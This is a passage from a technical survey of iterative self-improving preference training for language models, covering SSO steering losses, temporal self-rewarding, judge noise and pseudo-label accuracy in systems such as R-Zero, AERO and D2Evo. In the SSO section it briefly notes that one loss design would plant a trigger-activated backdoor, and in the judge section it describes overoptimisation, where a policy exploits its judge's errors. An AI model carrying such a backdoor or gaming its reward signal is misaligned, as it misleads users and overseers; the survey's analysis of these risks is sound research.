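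The policy then answers three times. Write $x$ for the plain prompt, $x^+$ for the prompt with the good principle and $x^-$ for the prompt with the bad one. The three answers are $y^o$, $y^+$ and $y^-$ respectively. If $L(a;\, b, c)$ is the preference loss for prompt $a$ with $b$ chosen and $c$ rejected, the full loss is

$$L_{\text{SSO}} = W\,\big[\,L(x;\, y^+, y^-) + \theta\, G\,\big], \qquad G = L(x^+;\, y^+, y^-) + L(x^-;\, y^o, y^+)$$

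The term $L(x;\, y^+, y^-)$ is an ordinary preference loss on the plain prompt, and most of the experiments use IPO for it. The steering loss $G$, which has a small weight $\theta$ of 0.1, trains the policy's behaviour under the two principles and so shapes the pairs it will write in the next round.

Under the good principle, $G$ trains the policy to favour the good answer over the bad one. Under the bad principle, Xiang and colleagues use the plain answer $y^o$ as the preferred answer instead of the bad one. They rejected the direct counterpart, $L(x^-;\, y^-, y^+)$, which favours the bad answer over the good one, because it creates a backdoor through which the policy learns to produce harmful or useless text whenever a prompt contains the right instruction. They also wanted the bad answer to resemble what the policy writes without any principle.

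For the question about Southampton, suppose that in the good answer the policy names the bus and admits it has no current figures, in the bad answer it claims that most commuters take the tram, and in the plain answer it invents percentages. The actual loss trains the policy to invent percentages under the bad principle, a mistake it already makes, whereas the obvious loss would train it to claim that most commuters take the tram. In the next round, the rejected response generated under the bad principle should therefore be closer to the policy's real mistakes.

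In this design, ordinary preference training moves the plain answer towards the good one, while the steering loss moves the bad answer towards the plain one. The quality gap can therefore last only if the good principle keeps producing better answers than the policy's default. Otherwise, the good and bad answers converge just as two ordinary samples do.

### The on-policy weight

The factor $W$ is meant to keep both responses likely under the plain prompt. Let $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ be the average log-probability per token of the good and bad answers. Then

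$$W = \sigma\big(-(\alpha\,\ell^+ + (1-\alpha)\,\ell^-)\big) = \frac{1}{1+m}$$

with $\alpha$ at 0.66. Here $m$ is a weighted geometric mean of the token probabilities in the two answers. If $m$ is 0.8, the weight is 0.56, and if $m$ is 0.1, the weight is 0.91.

As a simple multiplier, then, $W$ would give *more* weight to the pairs the policy is less likely to write. The on-policy effect arises because Xiang and colleagues let the gradient pass through $W$ instead of treating it as a constant. With IPO, the expression in square brackets is a sum of squares and cannot be negative, so training can reduce the total loss by reducing $W$, which requires making the two responses more probable. The push towards the chosen response is about twice as strong as the push towards the rejected one. This effect may also offset the fall in the chosen response's probability that often accompanies DPO.

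### Three rounds with and without steering

Xiang and colleagues split UltraFeedback's 60,000 prompts into three equal parts and used one per round. The baseline used the same contrastive principles and preference loss, but not $W$ or $G$. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as judge. "SFT" marks a model with only supervised fine-tuning, and "Instruct" marks the developer's own aligned version.

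| Starting model | Loss | Start | Baseline, rounds 1 to 3 | SSO, rounds 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B SFT | IPO | 6.4% | 12.3, 14.9, 2.6 | 10.2, 12.5, 15.0 |
| Qwen2 7B SFT | IPO | 12.1% | 12.5, 14.5, 16.9 | 12.9, 15.0, 17.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | IPO | 32.8% | 40.2, 37.8, 27.2 | 39.0, 40.7, 39.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | DPO | 32.8% | 37.7, 38.2, 40.0 | 35.1, 37.5, 41.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | IPO | 33.6% | 37.4, 35.5, 25.6 | 36.6, 37.6, 33.1 |
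| Qwen2 7B Instruct | IPO | 33.2% | 34.6, 32.0, 30.7 | 34.9, 35.1, 36.2 |

The first row supports SSO most clearly. The baseline led for two rounds and then collapsed, while SSO rose steadily to about the level of the baseline's peak. The baseline's answers averaged 1,465 characters in the first round, 2,628 in the second and 9,160 in the third. The researchers capped sampled answers at 2,048 tokens, or roughly 9,000 characters of English. If the same cap applied in the evaluation, the third-round model probably failed to end most of its answers before the cap cut them off, which is a more specific fault than a lack of informative pairs.

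SSO's own results were mixed in the third round. Its answers had grown to 2,274 characters, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.37 to 6.96. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems was 60.4%, compared with 62.9% before any preference training.

Other results weaken the claim that contrastive principles must fail after a few rounds. On Qwen2 SFT, the baseline improved in every round and finished only 0.4 points behind SSO. On Llama 3.1 Instruct, the baseline fell to 27.2% with IPO but climbed to 40.0% with DPO. Average answer lengths in the third round were almost the same for both losses, at 2,936 and 2,947 characters, so length does not explain the difference. The choice of loss mattered more here than whether steering was used. On Llama 3 Instruct, SSO lost 4.5 points in the third round and ended slightly below its starting point, though well above the baseline.

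A further comparison used UltraFeedback's existing pairs, which were labelled by GPT-4 and don't change as the policy improves. With IPO on Qwen2 Instruct, the win rate was 35.6% after the first round, 31.0% after the second and 19.3% after the third, and accuracy on a harder mathematics test fell from 50.4% to 30.6%. The policy did not generate these pairs, so a shrinking gap between its own answers cannot have caused this decline. Some of the baseline's losses in the IPO runs may also have a cause other than a shrinking gap.

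### Judged accuracy and what it was worth

GPT-4 judged that the signal accuracy of the baseline's pairs fell over the rounds, while that of SSO's pairs held steady. Xiang and colleagues plotted these results without stating the values, and they could detect only fairly large changes with a sample of 200 prompts. The direction of the results does match their hypothesis, though.

Their later filtering of the data gives a rougher but larger check. They pooled the pairs that all their models and methods had produced in the first two rounds. From the third round they kept only SSO's pairs, because the other methods' labels were often less accurate. Removing duplicates and pairs with very unequal lengths left about 226,000 pairs. Two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, then judged each pair, and the researchers dropped it if either model preferred the rejected response, which left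 only 110,000. Some of the disagreement must come from the judges' errors, but a label derived from an instruction is evidently far from certain to be correct.

Balancing the lengths left just over 50,000 pairs. GPT-4o's judgments matched 80.5% of these labels, or 98% counting the inconclusive ones. Because the pairs came from many models, they were less on-policy than a fresh round of samples, but training Llama 3.1 SFT on them in a single stage gave a win rate of 18.0%, compared with 15.0% after three rounds of SSO. The two setups differ in several ways, including the diversity of the answers, but the result suggests that better labels can make up for some loss of on-policy data.

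The ablation removed each part of SSO in turn. These are the win rates and average lengths in characters after the third round:

| Version | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Length | Qwen2 Instruct | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SSO | 39.6% | 2,670 | 36.2% | 2,789 |
| Without the weight $W$ | 30.4% | 2,805 | 36.1% | 4,512 |
| Without the steering loss $G$ | 34.3% | 2,675 | 36.0% | 2,799 |
| Without either | 27.2% | 2,936 | 30.7% | 4,458 |

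On Llama 3.1, the weight $W$ made a larger difference than the steering loss $G$, even though the steering loss was the part designed to keep labels accurate. The weight also provided nearly all the control over length. On Qwen2, removing $W$ let the answers grow to 4,512 characters, while removing $G$ barely changed their length. Either part alone was enough to preserve Qwen2's win rate. SSO's stability in these runs therefore seems to come more from keeping the policy close to text it already assigns high probability than from keeping the two responses apart.

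### A separate generator

In their June 2025 revision, Xiang and colleagues moved the steering loss out of the policy's training and into a separate model that generates the data. The $L^+$ part of the loss keeps the generator's chosen responses better than its rejected ones, while $L^-$ keeps the rejected responses close to ordinary answers. The policy then learns from these pairs, usually with plain DPO.

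With this separation, the policy that people will use no longer trains on prompts containing bad principles, so any remaining backdoor is in the generator. But it also requires training a second model, whose answers stay on-policy only while it remains similar to the policy. The revision also replaces the seven fixed features with principles that another language model, Qwen2.5 72B in the main experiments, writes for each prompt. The October version used no outside model to generate its pairs.

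Contrastive principles alone raised the win rate of a version of Llama 3 8B from 20.6% to 29.5%. Adding $L^+$ gave 33.6%, adding $L^-$ gave 32.0%, and adding both gave 35.0%. On the harder Arena-Hard prompts, the full method scored 29.6 and the baseline 27.9, each with a margin of error of about two points. The researchers also tried a different $L^-$ that they expected to produce responses that were less on-policy. It reduced the win rate from 35.0% to 31.8% on Llama 3 and from 43.0% to 38.6% on Qwen2, which fairly directly supports using on-policy rejected responses.

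SSO's lead over the baseline depends on the training loss and on the model that writes the principles. SSO led by 3.5 points on the Llama 3 model and 1.4 on Qwen2 when IPO replaced DPO. Its lead on Llama 3 shrank from 5.5 points to 2.2 when a three-billion-parameter model wrote the principles.

One experiment in the revision gives evidence about label accuracy separately from learnability. Xiang and colleagues used the pairs to train a reward model, which learns only which response is better, so it matters less whether the policy would have written either one. On RewardBench, which tests how well reward models rank answers, training on 60,000 SSO pairs gave a score of 80.0, and training on the same number of baseline pairs gave 78.9. The difference was larger when they added the pairs to a strong existing dataset that scored 84.5 by itself. SSO's pairs raised this score to 86.3, while the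 baseline's lowered it to 83.5. SSO's labels do seem to be better, though the gain is modest when the pairs are used alone.

### Rejected responses from the past, chosen ones from the future

In ordinary self-rewarding, the score gap between the two responses shrinks ninefold. Wang and colleagues' temporal self-rewarding addresses this by taking the responses from different stages of training, without needing a bad principle.

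At the start of a round, the current policy and the initial fine-tuned model each write seven answers to every prompt, and the current policy scores all fourteen. The current policy's best answer becomes the chosen response. The rejected response is the initial model's worst answer, unless the current policy wrote one with an equal or lower score. Wang and colleagues call this *anchored rejection*. Training on these pairs with DPO produces a temporary model, which stands in for the next generation of the policy.

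The temporary model then writes seven answers to the same prompts. If its best answer scores higher than the current policy's best, that answer replaces the chosen response, while the rejected response stays the same. The researchers then discard the temporary model and train the current policy on the upgraded pairs. The current policy does all the judging, so the method improves the responses in the pairs but not the scoring.

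Each round of the temporal method includes two DPO runs, so Wang and colleagues compare two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding and describe the two as using equal compute. The number of DPO runs is equal, but the temporal method samples 21 answers per prompt in each round, which comes to 50% more answers than ordinary self-rewarding over the whole comparison. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

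| Starting model | Start | Self-rewarding, round 4 | Temporal, round 1 | Temporal, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.0% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 19.9% | 20.5% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.0% | 35.6% | 30.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.5% | 21.5% | 27.9% | 34.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.7% | 25.5% | 32.1% | 30.6% |

On three of the five models, the temporal method improved again in the second round and clearly led ordinary self-rewarding. Its scores fell in that round on the smallest model and Mistral, although it stayed ahead of self-rewarding on Mistral. On Llama 3.1 8B, it also led on Arena-Hard, scoring 14.6 against self-rewarding's peak of 9.4.

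The second-round gain is less reliable with a different judge. When AutoJ 13B, a model built to evaluate answers, scored Llama 3.1 8B's responses, the temporal method's length-corrected win rate fell from 26.6% in the first round to 19.9% in the second. Ordinary self-rewarding with the same judge peaked at 21.4%. The temporal method's uncorrected win rate rose from 31.3% to 35.4% over the same two rounds, probably partly because its answers got longer.

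### Where the temporal method's gain comes from

To separate the effects of the two changes, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B for four rounds with anchored rejection alone, taking every chosen response from the current policy.

| Method on Llama 3.1 8B | DPO runs | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, 4 rounds | 4 | 19.9% | 19.7% | 8.8 |
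| Anchored rejection only, 4 rounds | 4 | 25.7% | 29.1% | 13.4 |
| Full temporal method, 2 rounds | 4 | 27.9% | 29.4% | 14.6 |

The old rejected responses account for about 72% of the improvement over self-rewarding in length-controlled win rate and 96% in plain win rate. The temporary model adds little by comparison, though it halves the number of rounds needed. The ablation has no run that pairs the temporary model's chosen responses with ordinary rejected ones, so the effect of the chosen responses alone is unknown.

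The timing of the gains also fits the explanation. In the first round, the current policy and the initial model are the same, so anchored rejection amounts to picking the worst of fourteen samples instead of seven. Its length-controlled win rate in that round was only 1.1 points higher than self-rewarding's. The lead grew to 4.0 points in the second round and 7.2 in the third, as the policy moved away from its starting point.

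### Whether old answers stay on-policy

These results are in tension with the on-policy argument. Wang and colleagues expect the current policy to give the old answers a very low probability, and they present this as an advantage because it clearly signals what to avoid. But according to the research on squeezing, a very low probability makes a rejected response uninformative and potentially harmful.

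The old answers may be less unlikely than that description suggests. Each DPO run made one pass over at most 5,000 pairs in batches of 32, which is fewer than 160 updates at a low learning rate. If several rounds lower the log-probability of a 300-token answer by 10, the whole answer becomes 22,000 times less likely, but the average probability of each token falls by only about 3%. The gate in Gradient-Gated DPO uses this average, so it would hardly change. Such an answer is still close, sentence by sentence, to what the policy writes, while a deliberately false or unhelpful answer may not be.

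Another possible explanation is better labels. The current policy is an unreliable judge of its own near-identical answers, but it can more easily tell its best answer from a weaker model's worst. Anchored rejection would then help mainly by raising label accuracy, though it would also make the rejected response somewhat less on-policy. The two explanations are compatible. Telling them apart would require the label accuracy and the average token probability of the old answers in every round. Wang and colleagues tracked neither, though they did track the score gap and the similarity between the responses.

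Their experiments also include the opposite arrangement, SPIN, in which only the rejected response comes from the current policy. Starting from the same model, which had an 8.7% win rate, SPIN scored between 5.0% and 8.9% over four rounds. A variant that rejected the policy's lowest-scoring answer reached 9.8% at best. So taking the rejected response from the current policy was not enough to make training effective. The chosen responses, which came from the dataset, may have been too far from the policy's own, or not much better.

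An old model's answers must eventually become stale if the policy keeps changing. The run with anchored rejection alone may show this starting. Its length-controlled win rate rose by 5.6, 6.6, 3.8 and 1.0 points in successive rounds, and its lead over self-rewarding narrowed from 7.2 to 5.8 points in the last round. On Arena-Hard, however, it gained 2.0 points in the fourth round, more than in the third. A natural compromise would be to move the anchor forward every few rounds, so that the rejected responses come from a model that is worse than the current policy but still similar to it.

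## Labelling the pairs and why the labels become less accurate

An imperfect judge mislabels more pairs as the answers it compares become more alike, even if the judge gets no worse. If the judge also gets worse, label accuracy falls faster.

### A judge that stays equally good

Suppose the judge's score for a response is its true quality plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. If one response is better than the other by a quality gap of $\Delta$, the difference between their scores is $\Delta$ plus the difference between two errors, which has a standard deviation of $\tau\sqrt2$. The judge ranks the pair correctly when the better response gets the higher score, so

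$$\Pr(\text{correct label}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\tau\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The table gives the result for several gaps and noise levels, both in units of the original standard deviation of the policy's answer quality.

| Quality gap $\Delta$ | $\tau = 0.5$ | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.70 | over 99% | 97% | 83% |
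| 1.35 | 97% | 83% | 68% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 74% | 62% |
| 0.30 | 66% | 58% | 54% |

When $\tau$ is 1 and the gap narrows from 2.70 to 0.30, as in the earlier example, label accuracy falls from 97% to 58%. If each wrong label cancels a right one, the useful share of the training effect falls from 94% to 17%.

These figures assume that the judge receives the truly best and worst of seven answers. In practice it picks the answers with the highest and lowest scores, and extreme scores are partly luck. Write $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of true quality. The expected quality gap behind a margin $m$ is then

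$$m \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

At the start, when $\sigma$ and $\tau$ are both 1, the average margin is 3.82 and the expected quality gap is 1.91. After $\sigma$ falls to a ninth, the average margin is less than a third smaller, at 2.72, but the expected quality gap is only 0.03. The label accuracy of these selected pairs falls from about 95% to 58%, close to the simpler estimate. Someone monitoring only the judge's scores would therefore miss most of the decline.

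Repeated scoring helps if the errors are independent. Averaging $k$ judgements divides $\tau$ by $\sqrt k$, so averaging three raises the accuracy at a gap of 0.30 from 58% to 64%. Getting back to 97% would take 81 judgements.

Averaging repeated judgements does not correct a consistent bias. Suppose the judge adds half a point to longer answers, and the longer answer in a pair is the worse one. When the true quality gap is 2.70 points, the label is still right 94% of the time. At a gap of 0.30, the bias is larger than the real difference, and accuracy drops to 44%. Averaging 81 judgements lowers it further, to 10%, because it removes most of the random error that sometimes offset the bias. A length bias that did little harm in the first round can therefore determine most labels in a later one, once the gap has narrowed.

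### A policy that judges itself

In self-rewarding training, the judge changes every time the policy does. Yuan and colleagues tested the judge on a fixed set of responses that people had ranked. Before any preference training, the model agreed with the human ordering of 78.7% of pairs. Agreement rose to 80.4% after the first round of DPO and 81.7% after the second.

Under the formula above, and assuming all the test pairs have the same gap, that improvement corresponds to a 12% reduction in the judge's noise, which would offset a 12% narrowing of the quality gap. Against a ninefold narrowing, it would raise accuracy at a gap of 0.30 only from 58% to 60%. A judge can thus improve on a fixed test while its labels on the policy's latest answers become less accurate, and the test in this case doesn't measure its accuracy on those answers.

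When a policy judges its own answers, its errors in writing and judging are also unlikely to be independent. A policy that has wrongly learned that 55% of Southampton's commuters drive will tend to write that figure and to accept it as a judge, so all three judgements of the answer may repeat the mistake. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, suspect that such biases accumulate. They point out that a self-rewarding loop does not guarantee accurate rankings, and that gains in models of around seven billion parameters can fade after several rounds. Their method relies less on pairs that successive versions of the policy rank differently.

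When the scale has a fixed maximum, averaging the judge's scores can also turn ties, which the loop would have discarded, into randomly labelled pairs. If the judge scores each of seven equally good answers three times, giving five points with probability 90% and four points otherwise, all seven averages are exactly five only 11% of the time. In nearly every other case the averages differ, so the loop produces a pair even though neither answer is better.

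*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tries to improve the judge along with the policy. The model answers prompts, scores the answers, and compares its own judgements to pick the better ones. Training uses the preferred answers and the preferred judgements. Four rounds raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with about 35.5% for ordinary self-rewarding with the same length control.

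Training the judge helped the policy. The judge's agreement with human rankings also rose early in training, but this improvement did not last through the later rounds. The researchers suggest that the human-ranked responses differed too much from the model's own. They also name the five-point scale as a weakness, because it produced many ties and left little room to show improvement near the top.

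### A fixed judge and a changing policy

An outside reward model does not necessarily share the policy's errors. But if it becomes less accurate on unfamiliar answers, as Tang and colleagues warned of PairRM, $\tau$ grows as the policy drifts, and label accuracy falls faster than it would from the narrowing gap alone. Training also pushes the policy towards whatever the judge overrates. This is *overoptimisation*, in which the judge's scores keep rising after true quality has stopped improving or begun to fall.

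One response is to retrain the reward model each round on fresh preferences about the current policy's answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) examines this using simulated human preferences, which provide a known standard to compare the reward model with. Overoptimisation tended to decrease over the rounds as the reward models came closer to that standard, but the gains in performance also shrank.

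The starting policy for each round also mattered. Restarting from the original policy was robust, but it limited how far training could move the model. Other starting points often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. A good judge in the third round may therefore be unable to undo what the model learned from a poor judge's labels in the first round. Retraining also requires new preferences from a source better than the old reward model, and a loop without outside feedback has no such source.

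### Accuracy on questions with checkable answers

For open-ended answers, researchers can only compare one judge with another. Label accuracy is easier to measure on mathematics problems and many questions about images, because these have definite answers. Several recent systems work like R-Zero, in which one copy of the model (the questioner) writes questions for another (the solver). The solver answers each question many times, and the system treats its most common answer, called the *pseudo-label*, as correct.

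Most of these systems use GRPO instead of building preference pairs. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that rewards each sampled answer for matching the pseudo-label and compares that reward with the average for the same question. The labelling problem is similar because a wrong pseudo-label makes the wrong answers that match it more probable.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) checked samples of its mathematics questions against GPT-4o's answers. The pseudo-labels matched 79% of the time in the first round and 63% in the third. *VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to images. It had the questioner write questions about the same 200 images in each round and used another model, ChatGLM-Flash, to estimate the labels' accuracy.

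*AERO* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest series of measurements. In its system, a single model acts as questioner, solver and critic, and is trained with KTO, a relative of DPO that takes individual responses marked good or bad. In each round the model writes 1,000 mathematics and physics problems and answers each 16 times. Gao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and compared the system's labels with DeepSeek-R1's answers over five rounds.

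| System | Reference answers | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, majority vote | GPT-4o | 79% | 69% | 63% | – | – |
| VisPlay, majority vote | ChatGLM-Flash | 72% | 65% | 61% | – | – |
| AERO, majority vote | DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0% | 62.3% | 44.5% | 43.3% | 35.1% |

All three reference models make mistakes, probably more on harder questions. Suppose the vote's true accuracy stayed at 70% while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 95% to 80%, and the two never made the same mistake. The measured accuracy would drop from 66.5% to 56%. Errors in the reference could therefore explain a fall of about ten points, but are unlikely to explain one of 35. When the vote and the reference make the same mistake, the measurement counts it as correct, so the measured accuracy is too high.

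A pseudo-label accuracy of 35% is also less disastrous than 35% accuracy in labelling preference pairs, where guessing gives 50%, because a wrong pseudo-label doesn't reverse every pair. Suppose six of 16 answers agree on a wrong number, four are right and six give various other wrong numbers. If the six that agree are the chosen responses and the other ten are the rejected ones, 40% of the possible pairs prefer a wrong answer to the right one, and the other 60% compare two wrong answers. If every mislabelled question looked like this, a pseudo-label accuracy of 70% would give 70% correct pairs and 12% reversed ones, while an accuracy of 35% would give 35% correct pairs and 26% reversed ones. The lead of correct over reversed pairs would shrink severely, from 58 percentage points to 9, but training would still favour right answers on average.

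### Harder questions and shared mistakes

Gao et al. and He et al. both attribute the falling accuracy mainly to harder questions. The questions get harder because training rewards the questioner for asking ones the solver finds difficult. This change in the prompts is distinct from the narrowing quality gap.

VisPlay measures difficulty by the solver's confidence $c$, the share of its answers that agree with the most common one. The questioner's reward includes the term

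$$1-|2c-1|$$

which peaks when half the answers agree. Only questions with a confidence between 0.25 and 0.75 enter the solver's training data. AERO instead measures how widely the 16 answers spread, using entropy. It keeps questions whose spread equals that of roughly two to seven equally popular answers. At the upper end of that range, the winning answer may have only a few votes.

Questions the solver gets right about half the time are worth aiming for because their rewards vary the most. If the solver is right with probability $p$, the variance of its reward is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50%. If it always gets a question right, or always gets it wrong, the rewards are all the same and GRPO gets no training signal. But a vote is also least reliable on questions near 50%. *EVE* (Heng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the case for aiming at 50% assumes correct labels, which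 a system that labels its own questions cannot guarantee.

A vote can also magnify a small change in difficulty. If a solver gives 15 independent answers to a question with one common wrong answer, and each is right with probability 60%, the majority is right 79% of the time. At 40%, it is right only 21% of the time. When the wrong answers are scattered over many values, the right one can win with far fewer than half the votes. The accuracy of the vote therefore depends on how often the solver errs and how often it repeats the same error.

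VisPlay's results allow a rough separation of the two. In each round, the solver labels the new questions before it trains on them, so the starting model labels the first set, the model from round one labels the second, and so on. He and colleagues report how accurately each version answers each set:

| Question set | Starting model's accuracy | Accuracy of the model that labelled the set | Accuracy of the majority label |
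|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 39.0% | 39.0% | 72% |
| Round 2 | 37.5% | 42.5% | 65% |
| Round 3 | 36.0% | 41.5% | 61% |

The starting model's accuracy fell by three points, which confirms that the questions became slightly harder. The labelling models had improved enough to be slightly more accurate on their own question sets than the starting model was on the first. The majority labels still became less accurate, because voting added 33 points to the labelling model's accuracy in the first round but only 19.5 in the third.

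Harder questions alone do not explain this pattern. The solver's mistakes may also have become more alike. Training on its own majority answers makes its answers more uniform, whether or not the majority was right, and a vote among similar answers corrects fewer errors. He and colleagues did not test this directly, and the samples are small. If each set contained 200 questions, the 11-point fall in label accuracy would be a little over twice its standard error.

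### Replacing the majority vote

Instead of voting, AERO uses what Gao and colleagues call *independent counterfactual correction* to try to break up shared mistakes. It takes the two most common answers to a problem and has the model solve the problem again from each one, assuming that the proposed solution is wrong. If the two new solutions agree, their answer becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise, AERO drops the problem from the solver's training data.

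| Label source in AERO | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70.0% | 62.3% | 44.5% | 43.3% | 35.1% |
| Counterfactual correction | 72.3% | 75.0% | 64.5% | 61.0% | 50.9% |

The correction kept accuracy up for one extra round and slowed the later decline, but did not stop it. Part of its lead may come from leaving out problems where the two new solutions disagree, which are probably harder than average. The same model writes both corrections, so a mistake it makes consistently enough can survive them.

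Better labels had a modest effect on the trained model. Its average score over nine benchmarks rose from 45.7 to 48.5 with counterfactual correction and to 46.9 with majority voting, taking the best of five rounds for each method. Most scores kept rising on other starting models too, while the labels were presumably getting worse. But the smallest model's progress stalled, and Gao and colleagues name label noise as one reason, along with the model's limited capacity and a shortage of questions at the right level.

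In EVE, Heng and colleagues get the label from a program's output instead of the model's judgment. The questioner takes an image and writes a short Python program that edits it, along with four different settings. Running the program with each setting produces four edited images. The solver must then identify which image came from a given setting, or which setting produced a given image. Each image's setting is known from running the program, so the label is correct regardless of the solver's confidence or mistakes.

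They compared EVE with their own run of VisPlay on Qwen3-VL 8B, where they found that the accuracy of VisPlay's labels again fell over the rounds. These are the averages over eight benchmarks:

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisPlay | 66.48 | 67.63 | 67.45 | 67.69 | – | – |
| EVE | 66.48 | 67.46 | 68.21 | 68.43 | 68.69 | 68.68 |

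VisPlay was slightly ahead after one round, when its labels were most accurate, but its score hardly changed after that. EVE kept improving for longer, as one would expect if label errors were limiting VisPlay. But EVE led by only 0.74 points after three rounds, and the two systems trained on very different kinds of question. EVE also levelled off by the fifth round, despite its accurate labels. Its method works only where a program can determine the answer, which excludes most of what people ask an assistant.

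### Where accuracy rose

In two other systems, some measure of label accuracy went up. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with 20,000 existing mathematics problems instead of letting the model invent its own. Its system, EasyRL, first trains the model on 2,000 easy problems with known answers, then labels the other 18,000, which are harder, in stages. It accepts an answer if two attempts at the problem agree. If they differ, the model reconsiders its proposed answers, and EasyRL accepts the result only if the uncertainty is low enough. It leaves the rest for a later round, when the model may have improved. The 2,000 known answers stay in the training data throughout.

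Yu and colleagues could check the labels against the dataset's answers, without relying on another model. They report accuracy for the whole pool in every round, and separately for the harder problems that the system began using in later rounds.

| Starting model | Whole pool, rounds 1 to 3 | Harder problems, rounds 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 31.9%, 37.1%, 38.3% | 24.7%, 13.8% |
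| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 41.1%, 46.0%, 46.5% | 29.5%, 14.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 17.7%, 24.4%, 25.3% | 18.4%, 13.9% |

In EasyRL, labels on a fixed set of problems become more accurate as the model improves, but accuracy falls on the new problems in each later round, as it does in AERO and VisPlay. EasyRL is therefore a counterexample only while the questions stay the same. Both columns describe the same training runs, so the difference between them comes from the choice of test set.

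Deferring hard problems delays bad labels but does not eliminate them. In a longer run with the 1.5B model, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 37.1, 38.6, 40.3, 40.4 and 39.5 in successive rounds. Yu and colleagues suggest that accumulated label noise caused the small decline in the last round.

*RemoteZero* (2026), which studies reasoning about satellite images, also links a plateau to a fixed supply of questions. The policy's test accuracy rose from 63.2% to 71.3% over six rounds and was levelling off. When the researchers repeatedly doubled the pool of training questions, both test accuracy and the score from the system's verifier, which acts as the judge, kept rising. The rise in test accuracy makes it unlikely that the policy was merely exploiting the verifier's errors, but the rising verifier score does not establish that the verifier's labels were more accurate.

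*D2Evo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the more surprising case because its labels improved even though its questions became harder. It gives the questioner a real problem of medium difficulty with its solution, and trains it to write a new problem of similar difficulty. As the solver improves, harder real problems replace the earlier ones as examples. The solver's majority vote supplies the labels.

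To compare the rounds, Zhang and colleagues took 500 real problems and generated four new questions from each. The solver from the third round then answered every question ten times, and the researchers counted how often its majority answer matched GPT-5.2's. They measured difficulty as the percentage of the starting model's answers that were wrong.

| Questions from | Difficulty, 4B model | Label accuracy, 4B model | Difficulty, 8B model | Label accuracy, 8B model |
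|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 58.1 | 64.5% | 45.7 | 65.7% |
| Round 2 | 70.7 | 70.8% | 64.4 | 72.1% |
| Round 3 | 73.9 | 76.5% | 70.7 | 75.3% |

The same solver labelled all the questions, so improvement in the solver cannot explain the rise. The questions must have become easier to label reliably, even though the starting model failed on more of them. This is probably because fewer of them were defective. A question with missing information or contradictory conditions has no correct answer, so no vote can label it correctly. When Zhang and colleagues prompted the untrained models to write new problems, the label matched GPT-5.2's answer only about a third of the time. Some of the errors in the other systems may also come from badly formed questions rather than the solver's reasoning.

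The table does not give the accuracy of the labels that D2Evo trained on. In each round, an earlier and probably weaker solver supplied those labels, and GPT-5.2 then checked them for errors. The training data also included the real problems with their human answers. Real problems, known answers and a much stronger model therefore gave D2Evo outside information that R-Zero lacks.

D2Evo's benchmark scores were correspondingly steadier than R-Zero's. On Qwen3 8B, its average over seven mathematics tests rose from 47.2 to 52.5, 53.9 and 55.3 in successive rounds. When Zhang and colleagues ran R-Zero's code on the same model, the average rose to 51.9 in the first round, then fell to 51.3 and 50.4. Choosing the real problems at random rather than by difficulty lowered D2Evo's average by about two points, to 53.1. This was still higher than R-Zero's average, so matching the difficulty to the solver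 accounts for only part of D2Evo's advantage.

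## Choosing which pairs to train on

Most training loops sample more answers than they train on, so researchers must choose which two answers to pair and which prompts to keep. A wide quality gap makes a pair easier to label correctly, but the pair may be off-policy or the policy may have already learned it. When the gap is narrow, the pair is as hard for the judge to rank as it is for the policy.

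### The useful signal in a pair

If wrong labels cancel right ones, as before, a label that is right with probability $a$ keeps on average a fraction $2a-1$ of its pull. If the strength of the pull is also proportional to the quality gap $\Delta$, the expected useful signal is

$$U = \Delta\,(2a-1)$$

In the running example, where the judge's noise equals the original standard deviation of answer quality, narrowing the gap from 2.70 to 0.30 lowers label accuracy from 97% to 58%. $U$ falls from 2.55 to 0.05, or about fiftyfold. When the gap is small, $U$ is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap cuts $U$ to about a quarter.

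This illustrative calculation assumes that right and wrong labels produce equally large gradients, that the judge's errors are random, and that the gradient grows in proportion to the quality gap between the two answers. The last assumption is the weakest, because two equally good answers in different formats can still produce a large gradient. If gradient size did not depend on the gap, the useful signal would fall by a factor of only 5.6, entirely because of the drop in label accuracy.

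The formula also favours the widest possible gap, because it leaves out how often the policy writes the rejected response. To account for this, we can multiply $U$ by how often the policy writes responses of the rejected response's quality, relative to responses of average quality. We assume the chosen response lies 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, as the best of seven samples does on average.

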